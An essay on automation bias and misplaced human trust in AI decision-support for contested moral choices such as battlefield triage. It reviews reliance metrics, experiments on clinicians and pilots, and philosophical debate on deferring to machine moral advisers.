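# Misplaced trust in machine judgement when there is no agreed right answer

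## Automated advice and questions without an agreed right answer

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The operator is the person who receives the output and is accountable for the decision. Much of the research on how operators use machine advice concerns questions with a known answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. But some systems also advise on contested questions, which informed, competent people answer differently and no accepted procedure can settle, such as whom to treat first, whom to detain before trial, or whether a military gain justifies civilian deaths. An operator can trust a machine too much on a contested question without anyone being able to identify the mistake.

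### One tourniquet, two casualties

In an invented case, a medic has one tourniquet and two casualties, each bleeding from a leg. One is a 41-year-old sergeant whose wound the medic has been treating for several minutes. The other is a 19-year-old private with a fresh wound. A triage system on the medic's tablet recommends using the tourniquet on the sergeant.

Part of this is a matter of fact. Suppose the sergeant has an 80% chance of surviving with the tourniquet and 50% without it, while the private has 60% with it and 20% without. The sergeant is more likely to survive either way, but the tourniquet adds 30 percentage points to the sergeant's chance and 40 to the private's. Giving it to the sergeant therefore yields 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 expected survivors, while giving it to the private yields 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10. If the developers meant the system to save as many lives as possible, choosing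 the sergeant is an error, and anyone with the four probabilities can prove it.

The developers may have meant something else, though. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built a set of 62 triage scenarios around six attributes on which decision-makers differ, and most of the six bear on the tourniquet. A medic who values continuing care stays with the patient already under treatment, which favours the sergeant. A medic high in utilitarianism tries to save the most people, which favours the private. Someone high in protocol focus applies the rule, whichever casualty it picks out, even where that looks wasteful. Fairness, as Hu and colleagues define it, means valuing nobody more for group membership, identity or prior actions, and they count favouring people of high social status as a lack of it, so preferring the sergeant for his rank would seem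 to fail the test. Moral desert means giving priority to patients with more moral merit, for instance someone injured while helping others. That is a prior action, so fairness and moral desert pull in opposite directions if the private was hit while dragging a comrade to cover. (*ALIGN* (2025), a later project on steering language models, defines both attributes in nearly the same words, and the tension is still there.)

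Age raises a similar difficulty. The private probably has more decades left to live, and counting them could be seen as saving the most life or as valuing a person by identity. Rank is partly a factual matter, since a prediction that the unit would lose more people without its sergeant could turn out right or wrong. Whether rank should count for its own sake is a value question, and so is how much continuity is worth. On the numbers above, staying with the sergeant would save an expected 0.1 fewer lives. A better survival model would make that figure more exact, but it wouldn't settle whether continuity is worth the difference.

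Hu and colleagues counted a language model's choice as correct only if it matched a set target, such as high fairness or low fairness. One of their models was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that is small by current standards. With their most elaborate method, it made the matching choice 83.0% of the time when they aimed it at the high end of an attribute and 86.4% when they aimed it at the low end. These scores measure how well the model follows a value that somebody else has picked, and good scores in both directions mean an engineer could get roughly the same software to recommend either casualty.

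### Four reasons the answer key can be missing

Ground truth is an accepted record of the right answers, used to score a system's outputs or a person's decisions. Driving has a fair amount of ground truth, because traffic signs and the rules of the road determine many of the right responses. In other areas, ground truth can be missing for at least four reasons, only two of which make a question contested.

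Values can conflict. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, ask whether a medical system should propose a treatment that is less likely to succeed but offers a better and longer life. They also mention COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The problem there is partly mathematical, because no algorithm can satisfy all the notions of fairness that people hold. More data would not help in either case. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether ethics has objective truths, but the practical problem remains either way, because even if a right answer exists, the opposing sides don't agree on what it is.

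Experts can disagree. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), on the people who label data for machine learning, distinguishes disagreement caused by vague instructions from disagreement among reasonable people who understood the task perfectly well. Clearer instructions cure only the vagueness. Nor does averaging necessarily rescue the situation. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a case study on predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, takes up an earlier argument that merging expert assessments into one value makes no sense if they come from fundamentally different worldviews. If five medics choose the sergeant and four the private, there is a majority, and the four have learned nothing that should change their minds. (A dispute that a further test would settle is a different matter. Two doctors who argue over a diagnosis while the biopsy is in the post do not face a contested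 question.)

The outcome of the rejected option may never be known. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The usual example is lending, as in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail, where judges' earlier decisions censor the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict, since nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. In intensive care, the treatment decision determines which patients' recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary scoring for patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses experts' guesses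 about what would have happened, which the researchers admit are imperfect.

In other cases, the fact exists but nobody knows it. A patient who drops out of a drug trial either recovered or didn't, but the trial has no record of which. Similarly, the private may have a second wound under his body armour that nobody has found.

When an outcome is unseen or a fact is unknown, people who disagree can still agree on what evidence would settle the question. A question counts as contested when they can't agree on that, because their values conflict or experts have a standing disagreement. Real decisions often involve both missing evidence and contested questions. Even if judges knew what every defendant would do on release, they could still disagree over how many harmless people it is acceptable to detain to prevent one assault.

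The best-known official definition in this area is somewhat broader and comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment. Its manager, Matt Turek, called a decision difficult when it has no right answer and "trusted decision-makers disagree" about it, and when conflicting values, time pressure and uncertainty make it harder still. DARPA (2025) has since repeated that it is interested in decisions on which experts often disagree, rather than tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. Uncertainty and time pressure are in the definition for good reason, but they don't make a question contested. For example, a medic with ten seconds to judge whether an artery is cut faces a hard decision, even though the question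 has a right answer.

Turek also explained that conventional evaluation of AI needs people to agree on the right outcomes, because their agreement creates the ground truth. For cases without that agreement, DARPA borrowed a method from medical imaging. Radiologists dispute exactly where an organ ends, so researchers compare the line an algorithm draws with the range of lines that human experts draw, and call the algorithm comparable to a human if its line falls within that range. This is a sensible test of whether an algorithm resembles human experts, but it gives the medic little help with the recommendation on the tablet. If experienced medics disagree about which casualty to treat, "treat the sergeant" and "treat the private" both fall within the range.

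Outcomes are also an unreliable way to judge the advice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making that includes an experiment on insurance choices, explains that the result of a choice depends partly on luck and that the person choosing may have had different information from whoever wrote the answer key. The researchers concluded that they could not credibly produce a key of correct choices under realistic conditions. In the invented case, the private dies 40% of the time even if he gets the tourniquet, so his death would be very weak evidence about whether the medic chose well, and no evidence about whether continuity of care should have counted.

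### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, acting on the system's output. Pilots trust an autopilot when they believe it will hold altitude, and rely on it when they stop watching the altimeter. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Over-reliance means following a system's output when one should not, and the usual ways to measure it require a known right answer.

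Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, while discounting other information. For example, a doctor might accept a computer's reading of a heart trace and pass over the symptoms that contradict it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, used research on simulated flight to define two types of error that this bias leads to. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, as when a pilot overlooks a gauge in the red because no warning sounded. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive without checking it, or despite contrary indications, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert.

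Skitka ran 80 undergraduates through eight simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, and half of the students had an automated monitoring aid. On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed it 3.92 times out of six, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges always accurate. What makes this more than a story of blind faith is that the students underrated the aid. They put its reliability at a little over 81%, when the true figure was 94%. They trusted it less than it deserved and followed it into error anyway. (They also did better overall than the students without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84.)

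Complacency is a closely related failure of monitoring. For example, a crew busy with the radio stops checking fuel readings that a computer is supposed to monitor. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not get rid of it.

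Medicine shows the same pattern as the flight simulator. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing tasks, each with one dangerous prescription hidden in it. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%. When the system failed to flag the drug, students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios, far more often than with no alerts. The faulty system also flagged a safe drug, which students left out in 64.3% of scenarios. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong, and the prescribing system included a standard drug handbook.

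Training helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't change that rate but made the resulting errors larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate available. In that experiment, 27 radiologists saw suggestions from a simulated AI that they took for a real product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the wrong ones, accuracy fell from 82.3%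 to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These percentages cover only cases with bad advice, so they aren't comparable with the 7% in the pathology study.

The broadest recent assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task, in which people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. On people's autonomy more generally, the report finds little long-term evidence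 and limited access to data on real use. It also describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the text and the writers' own opinions shifted toward the views the model suggested. Unlike the other findings, this shift in opinion can be measured without knowing which opinion is right.

The error rates in the other experiments all depend on an answer key. Skitka knew which gauges were in the red, and Lyell and colleagues knew which drug was dangerous. Nobody has an answer key for the medic who puts the tourniquet on the sergeant because the tablet recommended it. Without one, it is unclear what it would mean to say that the medic trusted the system too much, and misplaced trust might go unnoticed even after hundreds of similar recommendations. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) anticipates systems whose users can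 choose to override the algorithm's recommendation. But when a recommendation is presented as the ethical one, a medic who doubts it may not be able to say so without seeming unethical to colleagues and superiors.

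## How trust can be misplaced when no answer can be marked wrong

In most experiments on reliance, a person answers a question, sees the machine's answer, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. The first answer matters because agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance. If a medic was already going to treat the sergeant and a tablet then recommends the same, the medic has agreed with the system without relying on it.

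### What the usual measures need

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) leave out cases of initial agreement when they measure appropriate reliance, because those cases don't clearly show reliance.

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice as a share of the whole distance to it:

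weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a medic thinks continuity of care should count for 20 points out of 100 in a triage score, the tablet recommends 60, and the medic settles on 40. The medic has moved 20 of the 40 points between the first estimate and the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 0 means no revision and 1 means full adoption of the advice. The weight is below 0 if someone moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. It becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the divisor is then near zero, so *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) excludes cases where the two were less than 0.15 apart.

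Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that giving advice a weight of 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own first estimate. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the usual case for averaging assumes that one exists, because it relies on two people estimating the same quantity and making independent errors that partly cancel. If the medic gives continuity 20 points and the tablet gives it 60, nobody can show that these are two imperfect estimates of one true number, so there is no special reason to choose 40.

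The switch rate and the weight of advice can be calculated without ground truth, but four other common measures require it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts only cases where the person initially disagrees with the recommendation. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that the person switches to, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that the person refuses. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, also depend on whether the person's own first answer was right. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. These two definitions, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*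 (2024) reproduces term by term, begin with a ground-truth label for every case.

An invented example shows what an answer key adds. A medic and a triage system disagree on 100 questions, each with two options, and the medic switches to the system's recommendation 40 times. Suppose an answer key shows that 50 of the 100 recommendations were wrong and that the medic followed 15 of those. The other 25 switches were then to right recommendations.

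| Measure | Formula | Invented example | Needs ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | No |
| Weight of advice | (final − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | applies only to numerical answers | No |
| Over-reliance | wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% | Yes |
| Under-reliance | right recommendations refused ÷ right recommendations | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% | Yes |
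| Relative AI reliance | switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 35 ÷ 50 = 70% | Yes |

Relative AI reliance is always 100% minus under-reliance, because anyone who disagrees with right advice must have started out wrong. With only two options, relative self-reliance is likewise 100% minus over-reliance. With three or more options those two come apart, because the person and the system can give different answers that are both wrong. (Definitions also vary. Raees and Papangelis print a version of over-reliance that divides by all the disagreements, which would give 15% here instead of 30%.)

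Without an answer key, only the 40% switch rate remains, and it can't show how much a medic over-relied on the recommendations. Over-reliance would be 0% if all 40 switches were to right recommendations, and 80% if all 40 were to wrong ones.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, but the pattern suggests that examples helped people take good advice and left them more exposed to bad advice. On a contested question, an experimenter could see only that people had switched to the AI's answer, and couldn't tell which switches had helped and which had harmed.

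Researchers have largely avoided this problem through their choice of tasks. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people classify birds, spot fake hotel reviews and solve mazes. Raees and Papangelis note that these measures have mostly been studied where the ground truth is fixed. Their review also excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so an experiment on a contested question would probably not have qualified.

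Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, go further and argue that even agreement and switching "presume binary correctness and a known ground truth". This is too strong as a claim about counting switches, which anyone can do without knowing who was right. It is fair as a claim about interpreting the count, because a 40% switch rate is neither good nor bad until someone compares it with something. They propose defining over-reliance by outcomes instead, as relying on the system and failing to get the outcome one wanted. That could work for someone who asks a chatbot for career advice and can report back in a month, but it doesn't help much in the tourniquet case, where the medics disagree about which outcome to want.

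### An objection, and five faults that need no answer key

Someone might object that trust cannot be misplaced on a contested question. If there is no right answer, no advice can be wrong, so a medic who follows the tablet every time has made no mistake. Some competent medic would have chosen whatever the tablet recommends.

The objection is right that a recommendation isn't wrong merely because one would have chosen the other casualty. But people who disagree about the best answer can still agree that some answers are bad. The medics who split over the sergeant and the private would all reject leaving the tourniquet unused. Trust in an adviser also covers more than the final answer. A medic who follows the tablet assumes that it has the right facts about both casualties and that the same facts would produce the same advice tomorrow. Those assumptions can be false whichever casualty ought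 to get the tourniquet. At least five faults can be checked for without agreeing on the right answer.

The recommendation can rest on a false fact. Suppose the tablet lists the private as having no pulse because a sensor slipped off his finger. The medic can check for a pulse by touching the private's neck, even though it is still an open question whether continuity of care should outrank saving the most lives.

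The system can give contradictory advice on equivalent cases. If the medic enters the sergeant first and gets "treat the sergeant", then enters the same two casualties in the opposite order and gets "treat the private", the order of entry has decided the matter. An observer can establish that without any view on who should have the tourniquet. (Researchers test language models for this by rewording a dilemma and comparing the answers.)

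The system can weigh values in a way that is hidden from the user. Treating the private gives 1.10 expected survivors, and treating the sergeant gives 1.00. If the software counts continuity of care as worth 0.15 lives, the sergeant's total rises to 1.15 and the software recommends treating him. A medic who counts it as worth only 0.05 lives gets 1.05 for the sergeant, and so should treat the private by the medic's own standards. Neither weighting is a mistake. The fault is that the screen shows only "treat the sergeant", which lets the medic assume a good value match, meaning that the system weighs the competing considerations roughly as the medic does.

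Advice can also be unrelated to the case. A tablet that froze while showing advice on the morning's casualties may still display "treat the sergeant" in the afternoon, when a different sergeant is wounded. The advice is consistent, and it may even match what a thoughtful colleague would have recommended, but it isn't based on the afternoon's casualties.

The fifth fault, which is in the person rather than the software, is that people can lose their own view. Deference means adopting a judgement because the adviser gave it, without being persuaded by reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a single decision, from dependency, a pattern of replacing one's own judgement and learning with the system's output. They note that either can arise without the other. An instructor could look for dependency by asking medics to choose before the recommendation appears and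 to explain the choice afterwards. A medic who can no longer do this without the tablet has lost some of their own judgement, even if every recommendation so far was defensible.

The objector could still argue that both options may be permissible. Perhaps a medic does nothing wrong by treating either the sergeant or the private. Even then, three of the faults keep most of their force. False facts still matter because they can make an impermissible option look permissible, such as using the only tourniquet on a man who is already dead. (If both options are permissible on the true facts, a false one does less damage, because the medic still makes an acceptable choice, though for a false reason.) An undisclosed weighting arguably matters more if both options are permissible, because only the medic's own values, or those of the medical service, are left to decide between them, and the software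 has replaced those values without the medic knowing. Losing one's own view matters for the same reason, although a medic could knowingly decide to hand over the choice between two acceptable options, which wouldn't be a loss of this kind.

Contradictory advice and unrelated advice are weaker grounds for calling trust misplaced. If both options are fine, tossing a coin is a reasonable way to pick, and a coin gives contradictory advice about half the time. The medic is still misled in a sense, because they believe the recommendation came from weighing these two patients. An on-screen notice that either choice is defensible and that the software picked one at random would largely fix this. Contradictions with a pattern are an exception. If medics tend to enter the higher rank first and the system tends to favour the first entry, then over a few hundred cases officers and sergeants will get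 the tourniquets more often, even though nobody decided that they should.

### Why the errors stay hidden

All five faults are detectable in principle, but people would often miss them. The reason is easier to see if we start with a setting where people do find out about errors.

Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 patients in a row from their symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust was often misplaced in both directions, but the experiment gave the doctors a way to correct it. After each case, they learned the right diagnosis and whether the AI had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

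That step isn't possible when the question is contested, because who lives and who dies can't show how much continuity should count. But if the sergeant lives, the tablet will seem to have been right, and the medic may trust it more, even though the outcome had no bearing on the value question.

Developers have a similar problem, and they usually solve it with a proxy label, a recorded answer that stands in for what they want to measure. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes how this works in the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One criterion is that a certain kind of plasma cell makes up at least 10% of the bone marrow, but experienced haematologists classify borderline cells differently, which sometimes changes the diagnosis. In Gitau's view neither expert is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a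 shared standard that nobody has fully written down. Software trained on one expert's labels reproduces that expert's version. Taking a majority vote hides which cells were borderline, and pooling data from several hospitals hides the differences between their conventions. A reported accuracy of 94% then means that the software matches a particular consensus 94% of the time, not that it is right about the patient that often.

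Gitau is writing about cells, where a diagnosis can at least be right or wrong. The substitution goes further with priorities. Suppose a developer asks nine medics who should get the tourniquet, and five choose the sergeant. The label becomes "sergeant", any system that recommends the private loses a mark, and the data no longer records that four medics disagreed. Over a thousand such cases, the product might also score 94%. A medic in the field could easily read that as a 94% chance that the recommendation is the ethical one, when it measures how often the product matches the panel's majority. Gitau mentions soft labels as an improvement, which record a probability for each option instead of a single winner. Here the label might be five-ninths sergeant and four-ninths private. That would preserve the disagreement, though the tablet would still have to recommend one of them.

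Next, the medic might ask for the system's reasons, but a contested question has good reasons on both sides. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used this fact to design the experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They generated four replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas, pairing each of the two possible decisions with each of the two values in conflict. For example, a parent might be offered a promotion that would mean less time with the children. Care for family supports turning it down, because parents care for their children by being present, and equally supports accepting it, because the money will provide for the children later. Ambition can also support turning it down, since refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer. Independent annotators confirmed that readers could identify both the decision and the value in each reply.

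The researchers then gave 121 people a choice of three advisers tailored to each person's answers on a values questionnaire. Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that argued from their own values toward the opposite decision (40% of choices). This doesn't show that they would have followed its advice, and some may simply have wanted to hear the other side. When Park and colleagues asked whom they would use for new tasks, preferences shifted toward the adviser that matched them on both reasons and decision. The first result still suggests that people are attracted to reasons that appeal to their values, even when those reasons lead away from the option their values favour. A medic who cares about loyalty to patients could find both "you have already begun to treat him" and "he is somebody's patient too, and nobody has started" persuasive, although they support opposite decisions.

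Explanations don't reliably help people catch errors, even when a question has a right answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, with no detectable difference between the two. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice also did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models tend to produce confident, fluent text, which users can mistake for reliability. If people can't use explanations to catch demonstrably wrong advice, they probably can't use them to catch a bad weighting of values either.

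Finally, suppose the medic thinks the tablet was wrong to recommend the sergeant over the private, and reports it. The slipped pulse sensor would produce this recommendation, but so would a deliberate decision to value continuity, and the two look identical on the screen. A reviewer who knows that competent medics disagree about such cases files the report as a difference of opinion. That explanation is more plausible the more contested the question is, so real disagreement makes ordinary mistakes harder to detect. Contradictory advice is even harder to catch from the field, because a medic meets each pair of casualties once and never sees what the tablet would have recommended if the names had been entered in the opposite order.

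Compare what happens over time with two invented errors. A system diagnoses a blood clot that isn't there. A second scan comes back clear, the hospital logs an error, and after 200 such patients the developers have an error rate and some idea of what to fix. Another system puts too much weight on rank when it sets priorities. After 200 pairs of casualties, its developers know how many people survived and how often the medics followed the advice. Even if fewer people survived than could have, that wouldn't prove a fault, since a system that values anything besides survival is supposed to accept some loss of life in exchange. Someone would have to open up the weighting, and nothing in the log gives them a reason to. (The contrast isn't absolute. Gitau's borderline cells show that some diagnoses never get a clean verdict either.)

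### When a clinician and a system disagree

If mistakes can pass for differences of opinion, how people respond when they disagree with a machine matters a lot. Medical ethicists have discussed this more than anyone. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss an invented case about a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. Blood thinners would treat the clot but might cause a dangerous bleed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose, but the experienced doctor, Parker, would give no blood thinners and monitor the patient closely.

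Pozzi and colleagues examine three general rules for such cases and find problems with all of them. One is that the doctor should defer to the system because it has processed far more data. They reply that a good record doesn't make a system an authority on treatment, and that accuracy is much clearer for a diagnosis than for a treatment recommendation, which also depends on the patient's wishes and the acceptable level of risk. Another rule is that the human should overrule the machine. Many official guidelines and the EU's AI Act require that people be able to do this, but the guidelines are vague about when they should, and a doctor who always overrules the system gets no benefit from it.

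The remaining rule is to call in a second doctor whenever the first one and the system disagree. This takes time that a patient with a lung clot may not have, and the second doctor might suggest a third treatment. The rule also provides no check when the first doctor and the system agree. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" for cases in which doctor and system agree and are both wrong, so that the doctor becomes more confident in an error. The switch rate also misses these cases, since it counts only cases that begin with a disagreement.

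Their proposal is to identify the kind of disagreement before deciding what to do about it. Parker may have evidence that the system lacks, such as how the patient looks and the patient's stated fear of bleeding. The two may instead have the same evidence and weigh it differently, which becomes harder to establish as a system takes in more kinds of data. Or they may differ over values. In this case both recommendations are cautious, but the system's is meant to reduce the risk from the clot and Parker's the risk of bleeding. The argument rests on a single invented case and includes no evidence that doctors who sort their disagreements this way make better decisions. The proposal does address the problem of the misfiled report, though, because a reviewer who has to identify the source of a disagreement has to check the pulse sensor before attributing the disagreement to values.

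The proposal probably works better for the lung clot than for the tourniquet. Parker has one patient, who can be asked which risk is worse, and the answer helps considerably to settle the value question. The medic has two patients whose interests conflict, and neither has the standing to decide for the other. Pozzi and colleagues also suggest that Parker could partly follow the system's advice by prescribing a short course of blood thinners. A single tourniquet can't be divided, and even where a compromise is available, it isn't automatically the careful option. If Parker noticed from the recommendation that she had underrated a risk, she has a good reason to move toward it. If she moved only because the system disagreed with her, the smaller dose is partly the result of the same weighting that produced the full one, and she still doesn't know what that weighting was.

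## Arguments for and against deferring to a machine on a moral question

If Parker lowers the dose only because the system disagreed with her, she is deferring to it. Some philosophers think this can be reasonable even on a moral question, and a few have outlined software for this purpose. Others think that a person who adopts a moral view on someone else's word lacks something important, even when the view is right.

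### The artificial moral adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe a program that takes in its user's moral principles, gathers the relevant facts and recommends whichever option fits the principles best. Their examples are mostly domestic, such as finding a restaurant for someone who cares about animal welfare. The argument for listening to such an adviser has roughly four steps:

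1. People often fall short of their own moral standards because they are tired, biased or badly informed.
2. Software could apply the same standards more steadily and with more information.
3. So when the software disagrees with a person's quick judgement, the software is more likely to have found what that person's standards imply.
4. Anyone who cares about those standards therefore has a reason to give the advice weight, and sometimes to follow it.

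The claim that people fall short is the best supported of these. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research in which racist intuitions distort the judgements of people committed to equality, and a study linking low blood sugar to aggression within couples. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make a related case for medicine in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021). They hope AI can help correct ignorance, confusion and bias, and use the allocation of donor kidneys as their test case.

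Giubilini and Savulescu use "steadiness" to mean that the same principles and facts always produce the same advice. They take the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements in terms of an "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake and never contradicts himself. Unlike Firth's observer, who judges for everyone, their adviser judges only for its user, so "you ought to do this" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A large part of the proposal's appeal is that users trust the software only to work out what their own values imply, much as they might trust an accountant about a tax rule.

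The claim that the software is more likely to have found what a person's standards imply assumes that those standards already determine an answer, which they may not do on a contested question. A vegetarian choosing dinner has told the software nearly everything it needs, but a medic who values both continuity of care and saving the most lives hasn't said how many lives continuity is worth, and may have no view until faced with two casualties. The software has to choose a number, and the medic may never see it. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the adviser could ask users what they think is right in various situations and derive rules from their answers. The software would then have to guess less, but a rule based on earlier answers is still a guess about a new conflict. They also suggest ranking all the options by how well they fit the user's standards, which would help if the medic could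 see that two were almost tied.

Some proponents of machine moral advisers expect some of the advice to seem wrong to the user, and they count this as a benefit. A utilitarian whose adviser recommends giving half their income to charity might decide to give a third instead, or might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. This seems a good use of an adviser, but it requires the user to argue with the advice, which is close to the opposite of deferring to it.

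Later proposals for moral advisers involve less deference. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares several of them. In the 1990s and 2000s, writers on machine ethics imagined "exhaustive" advisers, which would make moral decisions by themselves for people to obey. Landes and colleagues call Giubilini and Savulescu's design "auxiliary", since the user supplies the values and the software does the rest. In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that asks users why they believe something, or whether they have noticed that two of their claims conflict, and leaves the decision to them. In 2024, Giubilini and other colleagues proposed iSAGE, a language model trained further on one person's ethical views and past decisions so that it can show that person what their values seem to be.

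Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic assistant and iSAGE. They worry that users of an auxiliary adviser will feel their moral work is finished once they have entered their values. They cite a finding that people rate their own morality above other people's, and infer that users will rarely question an adviser built on their own values. This inference is plausible, but they don't test it.

### What a verdict leaves out

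Someone deciding whether to eat meat can take a friend's word that animals feel pain, but it seems odder to take the friend's word, without hearing any reasons, that eating meat is wrong. Philosophers call such a bare moral verdict pure moral testimony, and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, reviews explanations of why trusting it seems odd. One explanation, for which she cites Sarah McGrath among others, is that nobody has accredited any moral experts, and people disagree so much about ethics that it is hard to know whom to trust. McGrath also discusses the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Hills thinks this explanation is incomplete, because disagreement casts just as much doubt on a person's own judgement, yet people still feel that they ought to think the question through for themselves.

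Hills's own explanation is that people can easily pass on a verdict but usually can't pass on moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. A medic who understands why the private should get the tourniquet can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in their own words. The medic can also conclude that the private should have the tourniquet from the fact that it adds more to his chances, and can work back from the conclusion to that fact. They can reason in both directions again for the next two casualties, whose wounds are different. A medic who has only read "treat the private" on a screen may be unable to do any of this. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, which people acquire through practice.

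Hills also thinks understanding affects the worth of an action. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so in her view the action lacks moral worth. Strictly, her definition of understanding requires the verdict to be true, which nobody can show on a contested question. An instructor could still test the abilities that understanding involves by changing the facts of a case and asking the medic what follows.

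Landes and colleagues also cite the philosopher Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and that those who always defer free-ride on everyone else's. This seems a bigger problem with software than with a wise friend, because if a thousand medics follow the same product, the medical service loses a thousand separate chances to notice that the product's weighting is strange.

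David Enoch defends deference in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and sometimes required. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is valuable but denies that this is a reason to disregard reliable testimony. A medic, for example, doesn't come to understand a case by ignoring good advice about it. According to Hills, Sliwa sees nothing wrong with moral deference as such and thinks the standard examples look odd for other reasons. The person asking may be ignorant of something basic, such as whether killing innocent people is wrong, or may seem to be dodging responsibility, or the question may be so controversial that nobody could expect to find a reliable adviser.

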